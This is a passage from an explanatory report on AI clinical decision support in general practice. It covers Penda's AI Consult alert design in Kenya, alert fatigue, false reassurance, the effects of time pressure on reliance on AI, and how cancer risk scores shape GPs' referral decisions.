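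In the first version, clinicians pressed a button to ask for feedback, which they did in only about 60% of visits. A clinician who doesn't suspect a mistake has little reason to press it. In January 2025, Penda introduced a version that runs automatically. Whenever a clinician finishes typing in an important field of the record and moves to another, the software sends the record so far to GPT-4o. These fields cover the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis and medicines. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and a suggested action. After some re-engineering, this took less than three seconds on average.

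Penda first considered running the check only when the clinician sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change. But a check that runs too early flags gaps that the clinician was about to fill. During testing, closing a red alert about one field could start a check of the next field while the clinician was still typing in it. This sometimes led to a series of red alerts, until the engineers changed the trigger.

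| Colour | Meaning | What the clinician sees |
|---|---|---|
| Green | No concerns | A tick |
| Yellow | Moderate concerns | A ringing bell, which the clinician can open or ignore |
| Red | Safety-critical concerns | A pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing |

AI Consult responds so often that only its red alerts interrupt the clinician. Clinicians with access to the tool received 155,450 responses during the study, or seven to eight for each of their roughly 20,600 visits. If every response were a pop-up, a clinician would be closing one every couple of minutes. Penda therefore reserved pop-ups for problems that were likely to be real or to cause serious harm. Clinicians can acknowledge a red alert and still leave the plan unchanged.

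Penda set the thresholds mostly by rewriting the model's instructions, which define each colour and give examples. It added examples so that missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, would trigger red. In early tests, the model also returned red for many gaps in the patient's history. Korom and colleagues thought these alerts were not unreasonable, but acting on all of them would have required much fuller histories than Penda's clinicians normally recorded. Penda therefore relaxed the threshold. For example, it instructed the model not to return red for a missing sexual history when a patient has a mild sore throat.

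This was a sensible compromise, but it disadvantages patients whose important symptom seems unrelated to their complaint. If a GP using such a tool doesn't ask the tired woman whether she feels the cold, the tool may show a green tick, or a yellow bell that he never opens.

The instructions do require the model to return red if a serious condition evident in the record is missing from the list of diagnoses, even when the listed diagnosis is right. Korom and colleagues give the example of a vomiting two-year-old whom a clinician diagnosed with bacterial tonsillitis. The child's blood count showed anaemia, which the clinician hadn't listed. AI Consult returned red, and the clinician added iron-deficiency anaemia to the diagnoses. The alert reopened a search that had ended too early. But the clinician had described the child as "not pale", so without the blood test, the model would have had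 little evidence of anaemia.

### How more alerts can catch fewer mistakes

Clinicians who see too many unhelpful alerts may start to dismiss them without reading them, a habit known as alert fatigue. Making a tool more sensitive, so that it flags a larger share of real problems, usually produces more false alarms as well. As an invented example, suppose that clinicians make a serious oversight in 50 of every 1,000 visits, and that a developer can choose between two thresholds:

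| | Strict threshold | Sensitive threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Oversights that trigger an alert | 30 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Other visits that trigger an alert | 19 of 950 | 190 of 950 |
| Total alerts | 49 | 235 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 61% | 19% |

If clinicians act on 90% of the correct alerts under the strict threshold, they fix 27 oversights. They would have to act on 60% of the correct alerts under the sensitive threshold to fix as many. If they have grown so tired of false alarms that they act on only 40%, they fix 18, and patients are worse off even though the more sensitive tool finds more mistakes.

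Alerts are more likely to be correct under the strict threshold, but visits without an alert are also more likely to contain an oversight. Of the 951 visits without an alert under the strict threshold, 20 contain an oversight, or about one in 48, compared with five of 765, or one in 153, under the sensitive threshold. A yellow bell can get around this problem by letting the tool report a possible oversight without interrupting, but it helps only if the clinician opens it.

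At the start of Penda's rollout of AI Consult, clinicians with the tool ended 35% to 40% of visits with at least one red alert unresolved. The software also ran hidden in the visits of colleagues who could not see the alerts, and the share there was about the same. Penda then made the software more reliable, coached clinicians and showed them how they compared with their peers. The share fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others.

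Clinicians may have left these alerts unresolved because of alert fatigue, because they didn't see them, or because they read them and disagreed. Some disagreement was justified. One clinician complained that the tool returned red for injections even after the notes recorded that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down. But Penda's own review found that the red alerts were generally of high quality, so clinicians were probably ignoring a good deal of correct advice. They had also ignored correct feedback from the first version, which gave it only when asked, so too many alerts can't be the whole explanation.

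Red alerts were common even after Penda had relaxed the thresholds. Among clinicians who could see them, the first check of at least one field came back red in about 45% of visits at the start of the study and about 35% at the end. Some clinicians mentioned alert fatigue in their comments, and one asked for fewer prompts.

Clinicians can find alerts irritating and still depend on them. Prescribers in *A qualitative study of prescribing errors among multi-professional prescribers* found excessive alerts distracting but also saw a risk of relying too much on the system. A GP who closes every pop-up unread gets little benefit from the alerts, but he may still assume that the software would stop him from making a dangerous mistake, which exposes him to omission errors.

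### What a green tick may wrongly imply

Penda added the green tick because clinicians had been waiting in case an alert was coming. The tick confirms that the check has run, but it may also seem like approval. In the instructions for checking a diagnosis, green means that the diagnosis matches the record and that the clinician "may safely proceed".

The tick, like an LLM's agreement with the doctor's own note, doesn't cover questions nobody asked, but the woman's GP could easily take it to mean that nothing else was wrong with her. Each check also returns a single colour, so when a note covers both her bowels and her knee, the GP can't tell from a tick how closely the model checked either one.

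Korom and colleagues asked independent physicians to rate the records of a sample of visits, then compared their ratings with the final colour in each category. The table gives the share of records in which the physicians found a clinically meaningful error:

| Category | Left in red | Left in yellow | Left in green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 33.3% | 22.7% | 14.5% |
| Tests | 29.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |
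| Diagnosis | 46.2% | 35.3% | 20.5% |
| Treatment | 68.1% | 54.0% | 33.6% |

Green was a useful signal for diagnosis, since errors were less than half as common as with red. But physicians still found an error in about one in five green diagnoses, which is far too many for a clinician to assume that green means no error. For tests, the colour was almost unrelated to whether the clinician had made an error. This matters for a patient with a second illness, because the clinician may not have ordered the test that would reveal it.

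These figures don't show that green ticks caused any of the errors. They appear to include visits in which AI Consult ran hidden and the clinician saw no colour. The ratings were also rather subjective, as two physicians rating the same visit had only fair agreement on whether it contained an error.

Penda's patient-safety reports contain a few events that may have been omission errors. In three cases, clinicians with AI Consult made a mistake and the tool did not suggest a safer course. They missed a positive test for *H. pylori*, a stomach bacterium, wrongly diagnosed a child with a peptic ulcer, and used a medicine that is unsafe in early pregnancy. Nobody knows whether they would have caught these mistakes without the tool.

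### GPs' fears and the evidence on shortcuts

Some GPs expect AI suggestions to narrow their thinking. For *General Practitioners’ Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Systems* (2022), Buck, Doctor and colleagues interviewed 18 GPs in Germany, where the average patient gets 7.6 minutes with the doctor. One GP thought that, after receiving a suggestion, a doctor might not consider other diagnoses. Another feared that the system would put her on completely the wrong track. Of the 57 remarks classified as concerns, 24 were about diagnosis, more than any other topic.

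Some of the GPs also worried that they would have to watch the screen while the patient was talking, and one expected the consultation to drift into a standardised interview. A GP who is reading the next recommended question could miss a patient's pause before answering. Another GP feared nearly the opposite, that AI would recommend examinations he would put last and lead to too much testing.

These were mostly predictions, since only four of the 18 GPs had used an AI system and only two of those mentioned using one in their practice. The interviews took place between March and May 2020, before chatbots such as ChatGPT existed. The GPs recognised the danger, but interviews can't measure how often it occurs.

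In the master's thesis *Understanding AI's Impact on Clinical Decision-Making*, Mehri (2025) studied how clinicians reason with AI. The thesis used cognitive work analysis, which breaks a job down into the information people need and the decisions they make. Fourteen primary-care clinicians in Ontario talked through a routine urinary infection and a more complex case of mental distress, using either an ordinary record system or one with AI support. Mehri mapped their reasoning on decision ladders, which are diagrams of the steps between noticing a problem and acting on it. A clinician who goes straight from a familiar symptom to a treatment takes a shortcut across the ladder.

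With AI support, clinicians relied more on shortcuts in the routine case. In the complex case, they had more mental work because they had to combine the AI's information with everything else. This suggests that AI advice is most likely to end the search early when a case looks ordinary. The woman's loose stools, cramps and stress look ordinary, but she also has a thyroid problem.

A shortcut can be reasonable, because most patients with a simple urinary infection don't need a long search for other explanations, and the time saved could go to someone who does. The clinicians in the study responded to prepared scenarios and had similar experience of record systems and AI, so the study suggests where narrowing might happen but doesn't show that clinicians miss more illnesses as a result.

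*Black Box Warning* predicts that clinicians who rely on LLMs will sometimes fail to ask about allergies. The prediction is a reasonable inference from research on automation bias, but the article is an opinion piece by infectious-disease specialists and didn't test it.

### How prompts can extend the search

A prompt can also lead a clinician to ask a question or order a test they would otherwise have left out. In one of Penda's cases, the clinician had ordered only a urine test for a woman with vaginal itching and discharge. AI Consult returned yellow and suggested a swab, which the clinician then ordered. Across the study, key details were missing from the history in 58.9% of rated visits with AI Consult and 69.1% without it. The physicians who rated the visits saw only the notes, so some of this improvement may come from clinicians writing down answers they would previously have heard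 but not recorded.

The results were less encouraging for second illnesses. The physicians found that a relevant additional diagnosis was missing in 27.0% of visits with AI Consult and 26.7% without it. Red alerts like the one about the child's anaemia did not noticeably reduce these omissions overall, although Penda had written instructions specifically to catch them. The figures don't show narrowing either, but an average could hide it if alerts helped some clinicians find a second illness while green ticks led others to stop looking. Clinicians with AI Consult also wrote longer notes, which may have given the physicians more evidence of missing diagnoses.

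In their experiments, Sibbald's and Kostopoulou's teams also found little sign that a list of suggestions ends the search early, but they didn't test the effect of showing only one diagnosis or a green tick.

The Kenyan study took place in real visits, but its written records don't show which questions a clinician dropped after seeing a plausible diagnosis, whether the clinician looked at the rest of the chart, or whether a green tick made them stop searching. To measure premature closure, researchers would need to record consultations, compare what clinicians asked before and after a suggestion appeared, and compare those visits with similar ones without suggestions.

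False reassurance may be easier to study, because AI Consult's results were hidden from half of the clinicians. Researchers could take visits in which the first check rated a wrong or incomplete diagnosis green, then compare how often clinicians corrected it when they saw the green tick and when they did not. Korom and colleagues report error rates by colour, but not this comparison.

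## Whether time pressure increases reliance on the tool

Checking a tool's suggestion takes time away from the rest of a short visit. If an LLM suggests that the woman probably has IBS, her GP could check by asking about bleeding and weight loss and opening her old blood results. That might take two minutes, which he could otherwise spend on her knee or on explaining when she should come back. The evidence is mixed on whether doctors accept more wrong suggestions when they are in a hurry, partly because reading advice also takes time, so a hurried doctor may ignore it instead.

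### When a check is worth the time

A simple rule shows why time could matter even to a doctor who feels no stress and reasons well. It is an illustration, not a description of how doctors think. The doctor should check if:

chance that the advice is wrong × harm of following wrong advice > value of the time the check takes

Suppose we measure harm and the value of time in the same invented points. Following wrong advice does 100 points of harm, and checking the advice takes two minutes. In a 20-minute visit, the doctor would otherwise spend those minutes on something minor, worth 1 point a minute. In an 11-minute visit, the median in the Kenyan clinics, the doctor has to take them from the examination or the safety-netting, worth 4 points a minute.

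| Chance that the advice is wrong | Expected harm without a check | 20-minute visit (check costs 2 points) | 11-minute visit (check costs 8 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 points | Check | Check |
| 5% | 5 points | Check | Don't check |
| 1% | 1 point | Don't check | Don't check |

Under the rule, a more accurate tool can also let more errors reach patients. Over 1,000 short visits, a tool that is wrong 10% of the time makes 100 errors. Assuming checks always work, a doctor who checks every suggestion catches them all. If the developer halves the error rate, checking is no longer worthwhile, so the doctor stops and all 50 remaining errors reach patients. The rule still scores this as an improvement, because the 50 errors lose 5,000 points and the 1,000 checks would have lost 8,000. But the whole loss now falls on 50 patients, whereas before it was spread across all 1,000, who each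 lost two minutes.

Real checks miss some errors. If a check catches only half of them, it is worth half as much, so the error rate at which checking becomes worthwhile doubles, from 2% to 4% in the longer visit and from 8% to 16% in the shorter one.

The doctor could also save his checks for the suggestions most likely to be dangerously wrong. "Probably IBS" is a riskier suggestion for a 57-year-old with new symptoms than for a 25-year-old who has had them for years. But he would have to recognise that risk before checking the suggestion.

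### What a hurried check achieves

A hurried check may also be a poor one. In *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making* (2020), Van der Vegt, Zuccon and colleagues asked 85 final-year medical students, 16 physicians and 8 nurses in Australia to answer 16 clinical questions, first from their own knowledge and then with a search engine for medical articles. Participants had three, six or nine minutes to search per question, and after each question they rated whether they had had enough time.

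| Time pressure, as participants rated it | Correct before searching | Correct after searching |
|---|---|---|
| High | 30.7% | 41.0% |
| Medium | 35.4% | 54.9% |
| Low | 36.1% | 64.7% |

Under high pressure, participants corrected fewer of their wrong answers and changed more right answers to wrong ones. The table probably overstates the effect of time itself, because hard questions are likely both to feel rushed and to be answered incorrectly.

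An LLM would have answered these questions in seconds, but its speed doesn't make its answers quicker to verify. In an earlier study that van der Vegt and colleagues used to set their time limits, people took 6.1 minutes on average to answer a question by searching the literature. A GP who checked an LLM's answer that way would use more than half of an 11-minute visit.

### Pathologists with ten seconds per image

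Rosbach and colleagues tested the effect of time pressure on 28 pathology staff who were using AI. The group included 25 pathologists, two residents and one other staff member, and 15 of them had more than 15 years' experience. Each person estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test can miss a mutation if too few of the cells come from the tumour.

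The experts judged all 20 images alone. Two weeks later, they judged them again with an AI system's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images came with a 10-second countdown. The AI was a working cell-detection system that was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the others.

| | No time limit | 10-second limit |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, working alone | 13.6 points | 15.3 points |
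| Average error, with AI | 11.7 points | 12.2 points |
| Negative consultations | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those consultations | 19.4 points | 27.8 points |
| Reliance on the AI (0 to 1) | 0.48 | 0.54 |

On average, the AI cut the experts' error by 1.8 points without the time limit and by 3.1 points with it, though the difference between the two reductions was not statistically significant. A tool may therefore be most useful to people in a hurry, even if they rely on it more.

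Rosbach and colleagues counted negative consultations by checking whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, the share of tumour cells that one kind of DNA sequencing requires. In 38 of the 560 judgements with AI, or about 7%, the expert had been on the correct side without the AI but followed it to the wrong one. In 29 others, the AI led the expert from the wrong side to the correct one. By this measure, the AI misled experts more often than it corrected them, although their estimates were closer to the truth on average when they used it.

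Negative consultations were no more frequent under the time limit, but with only 19 in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. The experts' errors in these cases were eight points larger under the limit. Rosbach and colleagues did not test that difference statistically, and the errors varied so much that it could be due to chance.

The clearest effect was on reliance, which rose by 0.06, a statistically significant change. A statistical model that predicted each final estimate from the two earlier ones gave a similar picture:

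final estimate = constant + a × expert's first estimate + b × AI's estimate

The coefficient b, which measures anchoring on the AI, rose from 0.41 without the time limit to 0.48 with it, while a, the weight on the expert's own first estimate, fell from 0.57 to 0.50. If an expert gave two images the same first estimate but the AI's figure was 10 points higher for one of them, the model predicts that the final estimate for that image would be 4.1 points higher without the limit and 4.8 points higher with it. Even with the limit, the experts' own first estimates had slightly more influence than the AI's advice.

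Some extra reliance may be sensible, because the experts were less accurate alone when they had only 10 seconds, and people should give more weight to advice when their own estimates get worse. As a rough calculation, if the AI's typical error matched that of an expert with no time limit, the formula for the best weight of advice would give 0.50 without the limit and 0.56 with it. Rosbach and colleagues observed about the same increase.

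The measures may also count ordinary inconsistency as reliance. Experts who look at the same image two weeks later will often give a different answer, and no group judged the images twice without AI to measure this variation. The reliance score counts any change, including a change away from the AI's advice. An expert who first said 30%, saw an AI estimate of 50% and answered 20% would score 0.25. If hurried estimates vary more from one look to the next, the time limit would raise the score even if the experts paid no extra attention to the AI.

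The experts relied more on the AI when its estimate was closer to the truth than their own. Its coefficient was 0.74 in those cases and 0.30 when its estimate was further away. Part of this gap may come from the second look at the image, which would tend to improve a poor first estimate even without advice. Reliance fell by about 0.06 with each step up through four bands of experience, as much as the time limit raised it.

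An earlier paper from the same group, *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), reports almost the same rise in reliance, from 0.49 to 0.55. It appears to analyse the same 560 judgements, so it should not count as a second experiment. It adds that the experts' confidence hardly changed as their reliance rose, averaging 3.65 out of 5 without the time limit and 3.63 with it.

### Time pressure and diagnosis without AI

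Even without a tool to rely on, doctors may make more mistakes when they are in a hurry. ALQahtani's doctoral thesis includes three experiments on this question with senior internal-medicine residents in Riyadh. In each, residents diagnosed eight written cases on a computer. Those in the time-pressure group had no real deadline but were told after every case that they were falling behind, however fast they worked.

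| Residents | Seconds per case, with and without pressure | Accuracy score (0 to 1), with and without pressure |
|---|---|---|
| 37 | 144 and 156 | 0.53 and 0.54 |
| 42 | 96 and 152 | 0.33 and 0.51 |
| 75 | 86 and 182 | 0.44 and 0.53 |

In *The Influence of Time Pressure and Case Complexity on Physicians' Diagnostic Performance*, ALQahtani, Rotgans and colleagues (2016) used only a pair of coloured bars, showing the cases and time remaining, to put 37 residents under time pressure. The bars did not make the residents noticeably faster, so the researchers could not conclude that hurrying is harmless. For their next experiment, *Does time pressure have a negative effect on diagnostic accuracy?* (2016), they added written instructions to speed up. Residents under pressure worked much faster and made 37% more errors.

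Two other groups found no such effect. ALQahtani cites an experiment by Norman and colleagues in which residents told to be quick took about 30% less time than those told to be careful, and were just as accurate. Monteiro and colleagues found the same in a group that included experienced emergency physicians. ALQahtani suggests that extra time doesn't help if a case is too hard for the doctor, and that time pressure affects experienced doctors less. In the experiment with 42 residents, the gap was not statistically significant for the four hardest cases and almost disappeared among the more experienced half. These comparisons fit these explanations, but the team made them after seeing the main result, and the groups were small.

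The experiment with 75 residents also provides evidence on whether time pressure narrows the differential. After diagnosing all the cases, residents wrote down any other diagnoses that had crossed their minds. ALQahtani, Rotgans and colleagues (2018) counted the plausible ones, which averaged 0.37 per case under pressure and 0.51 without it. Over eight cases, that is about three alternatives instead of four. Hurried residents recalled fewer alternatives and made more mistakes, but the experiment does not show that one caused the other. The team concluded that pressure lowers accuracy by reducing the number of alternatives doctors consider. That is plausible, but their statistical model left accuracy out because the residents gave their diagnoses before listing the alternatives.

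If hurried doctors think of fewer diagnoses, a tool that lists some could help them most. But they would have to read the list, and these residents had no such tool, so their results don't show whether hurried doctors would read it.

In a smaller experiment, *Cognitive Frame and Time Pressure as Moderators Of Clinical Reasoning*, emergency physicians read a case that pointed to a blood clot in the lung. Time pressure made them faster but did not significantly change whether they listed the clot as a possible diagnosis. The main analysis included fewer than 40 physicians, too few to rule out a sizeable effect.

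Fast diagnoses are often correct. In *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, Staal, Alsma and colleagues (2021) gave eight written cases to 117 internal-medicine residents in the Netherlands and the United States. The residents averaged 115 seconds on cases they got right and 129 seconds on those they got wrong. The researchers compared each resident's correct answers with their wrong ones, so the result can't simply mean that better doctors are faster.

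The most likely explanation is that residents recognised easy cases quickly and struggled with hard ones. This does not mean a doctor can safely hurry through a hard case, because these residents chose their own pace. The woman's GP may be quick and right about most patients with cramps and loose stools, but he might not slow down for the one who has lost weight.

Staal and colleagues found that residents had only a partial sense of when they were wrong. On a scale of 0 to 100, they were about 12 points more confident in their correct diagnoses than in their incorrect ones. But they wanted to look something up in 59% of the cases they got right and 68% of those they got wrong, a difference that was not statistically significant. A doctor who checks only the cases that feel doubtful will therefore miss some errors.

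### Why experiments disagree about reliance

Researchers outside medicine have tested whether people copy an AI's mistakes more often when they are hurried. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) recruited people online to choose medicines for fictional sick aliens. Each alien came with a list of symptoms and a set of logical rules for treatment. The AI recommended the best medicine for about 60% of aliens, an acceptable but inferior one for 20%, and a wrong one for 20%. The researchers measured how often people chose the same medicine as the AI when its recommendation was inferior or wrong.

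In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. Those who saw the AI's recommendation before answering copied it 51% of the time without timers and 56% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. But people who had worked against a timer stayed fast after it disappeared, which made the timer's effect harder to measure.

In the second experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, either with timers throughout or without any. This time, those who saw the AI's recommendation first copied significantly more of its mistakes under time pressure. They also copied more mistakes than people under the same pressure who had to answer before seeing it. They were faster, and about as accurate overall because they also copied the AI's correct answers.

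These were puzzles with no patients at stake, but the lasting effect of the timer could matter in a clinic. If doctors who are used to 10-minute visits get into the habit of not checking the tool's suggestions, they may not start checking again when they occasionally have a longer appointment.

Other results are mixed. Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2008 experiment by Rice and colleagues in which people depended on automation more when time was short, and a 2022 study by Rieger and Manzey in which people relied on it less. They also cite Rastogi and colleagues, who asked people to predict students' performance with the help of an AI and found that those with less time stayed closer to the AI's figure. In a study of shoppers' price judgements, time pressure did not affect anchoring. Swaroop and colleagues cite Cao and colleagues, who found that time pressure could raise or lower people's reliance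 on advice they received after giving a first answer, depending on the task and when the pressure began.

One possible explanation is that hurried people choose whichever response is quickest. Choosing the medicine the AI recommends is quicker than working through an alien's rules, but if someone already has an answer, keeping it is quicker than reading an argument against it. None of these studies tested this explanation across different kinds of tool.

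If it is right, the same hurried GP could rely too much on one tool and too little on another. He might accept an LLM's "probably IBS" because it lets him move on to the woman's knee, then close an alert about her thyroid because he has already explained his plan. An experiment that tested only the LLM would show that time pressure increased his reliance on AI, while one that tested only the alert would show a decrease.

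### From a countdown to a crowded clinic

A GP who is running late has more choices than a pathologist who has 10 seconds left to give a number. The GP can overrun, shorten the next patient's visit, order a blood test or ask the current patient to come back. *How Do Contexts Affect Physicians' Clinical Reasoning?*, a review, describes interviews with 21 GPs about working out of hours, which they called "firefighting". They dealt with the immediate problem, stopped collecting information and made sure that reliable safety-netting was in place.

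Asking the patient to come back is a deliberate way to end a search early, and it can be safe if the patient does return. But it also means that time pressure may not show up as a wrong diagnosis. The GP might write "?IBS, review in two weeks" whether or not he had looked at the tool, and a study that scored only his diagnosis would miss the questions he had skipped.

Less experienced clinicians may have fewer ways to cope with time pressure. *Fourth-year medical students' experiences of diagnostic consultations*, a study of simulated primary-care visits, describes a student who suspected panic attacks and felt he had no time to think of anything else. He said he "just ploughed on with my one differential". This is a clear example of premature closure, but it is one student's account, and he had no AI tool.

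Checking a diagnosis also takes longer than checking an image, so an extra minute may help the GP more than a few extra seconds help the pathologist.

The pressure itself is different too. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists normally feel rushed by the number of cases waiting, not by a countdown on each one, and that tiredness and tension at work add to the strain. A fixed limit also puts more pressure on some people than on others. *Do nurses reason 'adaptively' in time limited situations*, a study of nurses' judgements about simulated patients, acknowledges that a nurse who normally works fast may hardly notice a deadline that makes a slower colleague anxious.

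None of these experiments varied the length of a patient's visit while the clinician used an AI tool. The Kenyan study didn't either, since it compared clinicians with and without AI Consult. Comparing its short visits with its long ones wouldn't settle the question, because patients with complicated problems tend to take longer and are harder to diagnose.

Researchers could test whether time pressure increases reliance on the tool by using actors as patients, as Kostopoulou's team did in its mock consulting room. They could randomly give GPs 10 or 20 minutes per patient, make the tool's advice wrong in some consultations, and record which questions the GPs asked. A trial with real patients would be harder to run because booking longer appointments may barely lengthen the visits, as Neprash and colleagues' analysis of American records suggests.

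## How risk scores affect referral, testing and waiting

A GP has to decide what to do at the end of a visit even if he doesn't know what is wrong. For the woman with bowel trouble, he can refer her to a specialist, order tests himself, treat the most likely cause, or wait, with safety-netting in case he is mistaken. He can also combine these, for example by treating her cramps while they wait for a blood test. A percentage chance of bowel cancer changes his choice only if it moves his own estimate past a level of risk at which he would act.

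In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes guidance for the National Health Service (NHS), uses a 3% chance of cancer as its threshold for urgent referral for suspected cancer. Urgent referral aims to get the patient to a specialist or a test within two weeks. The guidance shows GPs lists of symptoms and age limits instead of this number.

A simple rule shows what a threshold of 3% implies. It is a way to interpret the number, not an account of how NICE chose it. The GP should refer if:

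chance of cancer × benefit of referring a patient who has it > chance of no cancer × harm of referring a patient who does not

At a 3% risk, the expected benefit and harm of referral are equal if the benefit to a patient with cancer is about 32 times the harm to a patient without it (97 ÷ 3). A 3% threshold therefore suits someone who would refer about 32 patients without cancer to find one who has it. Someone who thought the benefit was nine times the harm would not refer until the risk reached 10%.

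In the earlier example, the woman's GP put her risk at 2%, saw a calculator's figure of 8%, and revised his estimate to about 5.2%. That small change took her over the referral threshold. If he had lowered his estimate from 40% to 15%, the change would have been much larger, but both figures are above the threshold, so he would still have had the same reason to refer her.

Asking one more question, or waiting, can also move a score across the threshold. Hamilton, Mounce and colleagues (2023), in *Protocol for a pragmatic cluster randomised controlled trial assessing the clinical effectiveness*, put the risk of lung cancer in people aged 40 or over who cough up blood at 2.4% from that symptom alone, 9.2% if they have also lost weight, and 17% if they come back with the same symptom. GPs are unlikely to wait when a patient is coughing up blood, but vaguer symptoms probably follow a similar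 pattern. A score may be low only because nobody asked about weight, or because this is the patient's first visit.

### What a score does in 1,000 patients

Suppose 1,000 patients have vague bowel symptoms and 1% of them have cancer. A tool flags 80% of the patients with cancer (its sensitivity) and leaves 90% of those without it unflagged (its specificity).

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
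| Flagged | 8 | 99 | 107 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 891 | 893 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

A flagged patient has a 7.5% chance of cancer (8 of 107), so a GP who follows the 3% threshold refers all 107. For 99 of them, the referral brings worry and perhaps a colonoscopy, and it uses appointments that other patients need. But that is about 12 needless referrals for each cancer, far fewer than the 32 expected at a 3% chance. The 7.5% rate would also compare well with current practice in England, where 2% to 6% of urgent cancer referrals end in a diagnosis, according to a government figure in News Anyway's *NHS trial offers GP blood tests to patients aged 45 and over* (2026).

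An unflagged patient has a 0.2% chance of cancer (2 of 893). A GP who tells all 893 that they probably don't have cancer will be right 99.8% of the time, compared with 99% without the tool. False reassurance harms the two patients with cancer only if the GP would otherwise have done more for them.

To see how often that happens, we also need to know which patients the GP would have referred without the tool. Suppose he would have referred 100 of the 1,000, including six with cancer. The tool flags five of those six, three of the four patients with cancer he would have missed, and 20 of the 94 he would have referred needlessly.

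| Whom the GP refers | Referrals | Cancers referred |
|---|---|---|
| Patients he would have chosen alone | 100 | 6 |
| Patients the tool flags | 107 | 8 |
| Patients he would have chosen or the tool flags | 182 | 9 |
| Patients he would have chosen and the tool flags | 25 | 5 |

If a doctor lets the tool decide, he refers two more patients with cancer than he would have alone, with only seven extra referrals. However, he no longer refers one patient whose cancer he would have suspected. He can catch that cancer by also referring anyone who worries him despite a low score, but this adds 75 referrals to find one cancer. The chance of cancer in that group is 1.3%, so under the 3% referral threshold he should accept missing this cancer, which is hard to do with the patient in the room.

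### How GPs changed their referral decisions

In *Using cancer risk algorithms to improve risk estimates and referral decisions*, Kostopoulou, Arora and Pálfi (2022) analysed the referral decisions from the QCancer experiment, in which 157 British GPs each judged 20 written patient descriptions before and after seeing a calculator's score. The GPs rated how likely they were to refer each patient urgently, on a scale from 1 (highly unlikely) to 5 (highly likely). The researchers counted 4 or 5 as a decision to refer, 1 or 2 as a decision not to, and 3 as uncertain.

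GPs revised their risk estimate in roughly seven out of ten responses. They changed their referral rating in only 26% (808 of 3,140) and switched completely between referring and not referring in 3% (95). Of these switches, 48 were towards referral and 47 were away from it.

Thresholds help to explain why estimates moved so much more than decisions. A GP whose estimate goes from 40% to 15%, or from 0.5% to 1.5%, stays on the same side of the referral threshold and has no reason to change the plan. Other considerations also seem to have mattered, because a 10-percentage-point change in a GP's estimate went with a shift of only 0.16 points on the five-point referral scale.

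The decisions did improve by the researchers' standard. The researchers called a decision appropriate if the GP was inclined to refer a patient with a QCancer score of at least 3%, or not to refer one with a lower score.

| Referral rating | Before the score | After the score |
|---|---|---|
| Matched the 3% threshold | 63.1% | 68.4% |
| Uncertain | 13.3% | 12.1% |
| Went against the threshold | 23.6% | 19.5% |

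The improvement was statistically significant, but it was smaller (from 75.2% to 77.5%) when the researchers left out uncertain ratings. They also used QCancer both to advise the GPs and to set the correct answers for these invented patients, so a GP who crossed the threshold to follow its advice improved by definition.

Many ratings still went against the threshold because GPs were keen to refer. About half of the patients had a risk of 3% or less, yet after seeing the scores, GPs were inclined to refer in 68% of responses. At least a quarter of those responses must have been for patients below the threshold. The researchers had not told the GPs about the threshold, and only four of the 94 who left comments mentioned it.

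The odds that GPs would change their rating were almost three times as high when the score was above their own estimate as when it was below. Kostopoulou and colleagues attribute this to caution. A missed cancer can kill the patient, while a needless referral usually does much less harm, so a GP may treat a high score as a warning but be reluctant to rely on a low one as a reason not to refer. One GP said that a low score "doesn't really influence if I change my answers".

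Caution may be only part of the explanation. The GPs who became less inclined to refer had estimated the risk at 22.6% on average before they saw a score averaging 3.5%. They then lowered their estimate to 7.6%, still more than twice the threshold. A GP who believes the risk is that high has good reason to refer the patient despite the lower score.

The third row of the table of referrals shows that the number nearly doubles if a GP acts on high scores and ignores low ones. This increase did not occur in the experiment, because GPs had overestimated the risk in 70% of responses and underestimated it in only 23%. There were therefore fewer opportunities for high scores to add referrals than for low scores to remove them, and the share of responses in favour of referral fell slightly, from 69.3% to 67.6%. Doctors who tend to underestimate risk could respond to scores in the same way and refer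 more.

The GPs may also have learned from the scores. In the second session, the estimates they gave before seeing the score were 1.6 points closer to QCancer's than in the first session. This gain is small, but it would help when GPs don't use the calculator.

### Telling patients apart and being willing to refer

Two GPs can refer different numbers of patients because one is better at recognising cancer, or because one needs less evidence before acting. Signal detection theory, a method psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, separates these two causes. Discrimination, also called sensitivity, is how well a doctor tells patients with cancer from patients without it. Response bias is the doctor's willingness to refer. The sensitivity reported for a diagnostic tool, such as 80%, is a different measure that reflects both, since a doctor could reach 100% by referring everybody.

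Researchers can calculate both from H, the share of patients with cancer whom the doctor refers, and F, the share of patients without cancer whom he refers:

discrimination = z(H) − z(F)

willingness to refer = [z(H) + z(F)] ÷ 2

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Textbooks usually put a minus sign in front of the second formula, which makes a higher score mean more reluctance. Three invented GPs show the difference:

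| GP | Refers with cancer (H) | Refers without cancer (F) | Discrimination | Willingness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr A | 80% | 20% | 1.7 | 0 |
| Dr B | 90% | 34% | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| Dr C | 86% | 14% | 2.2 | 0 |

Dr B is no better than Dr A at recognising cancer, but she finds more cancers because she refers more patients, both with and without cancer. Dr C finds more cancers than Dr A while referring fewer healthy patients, which requires better judgement or better information.

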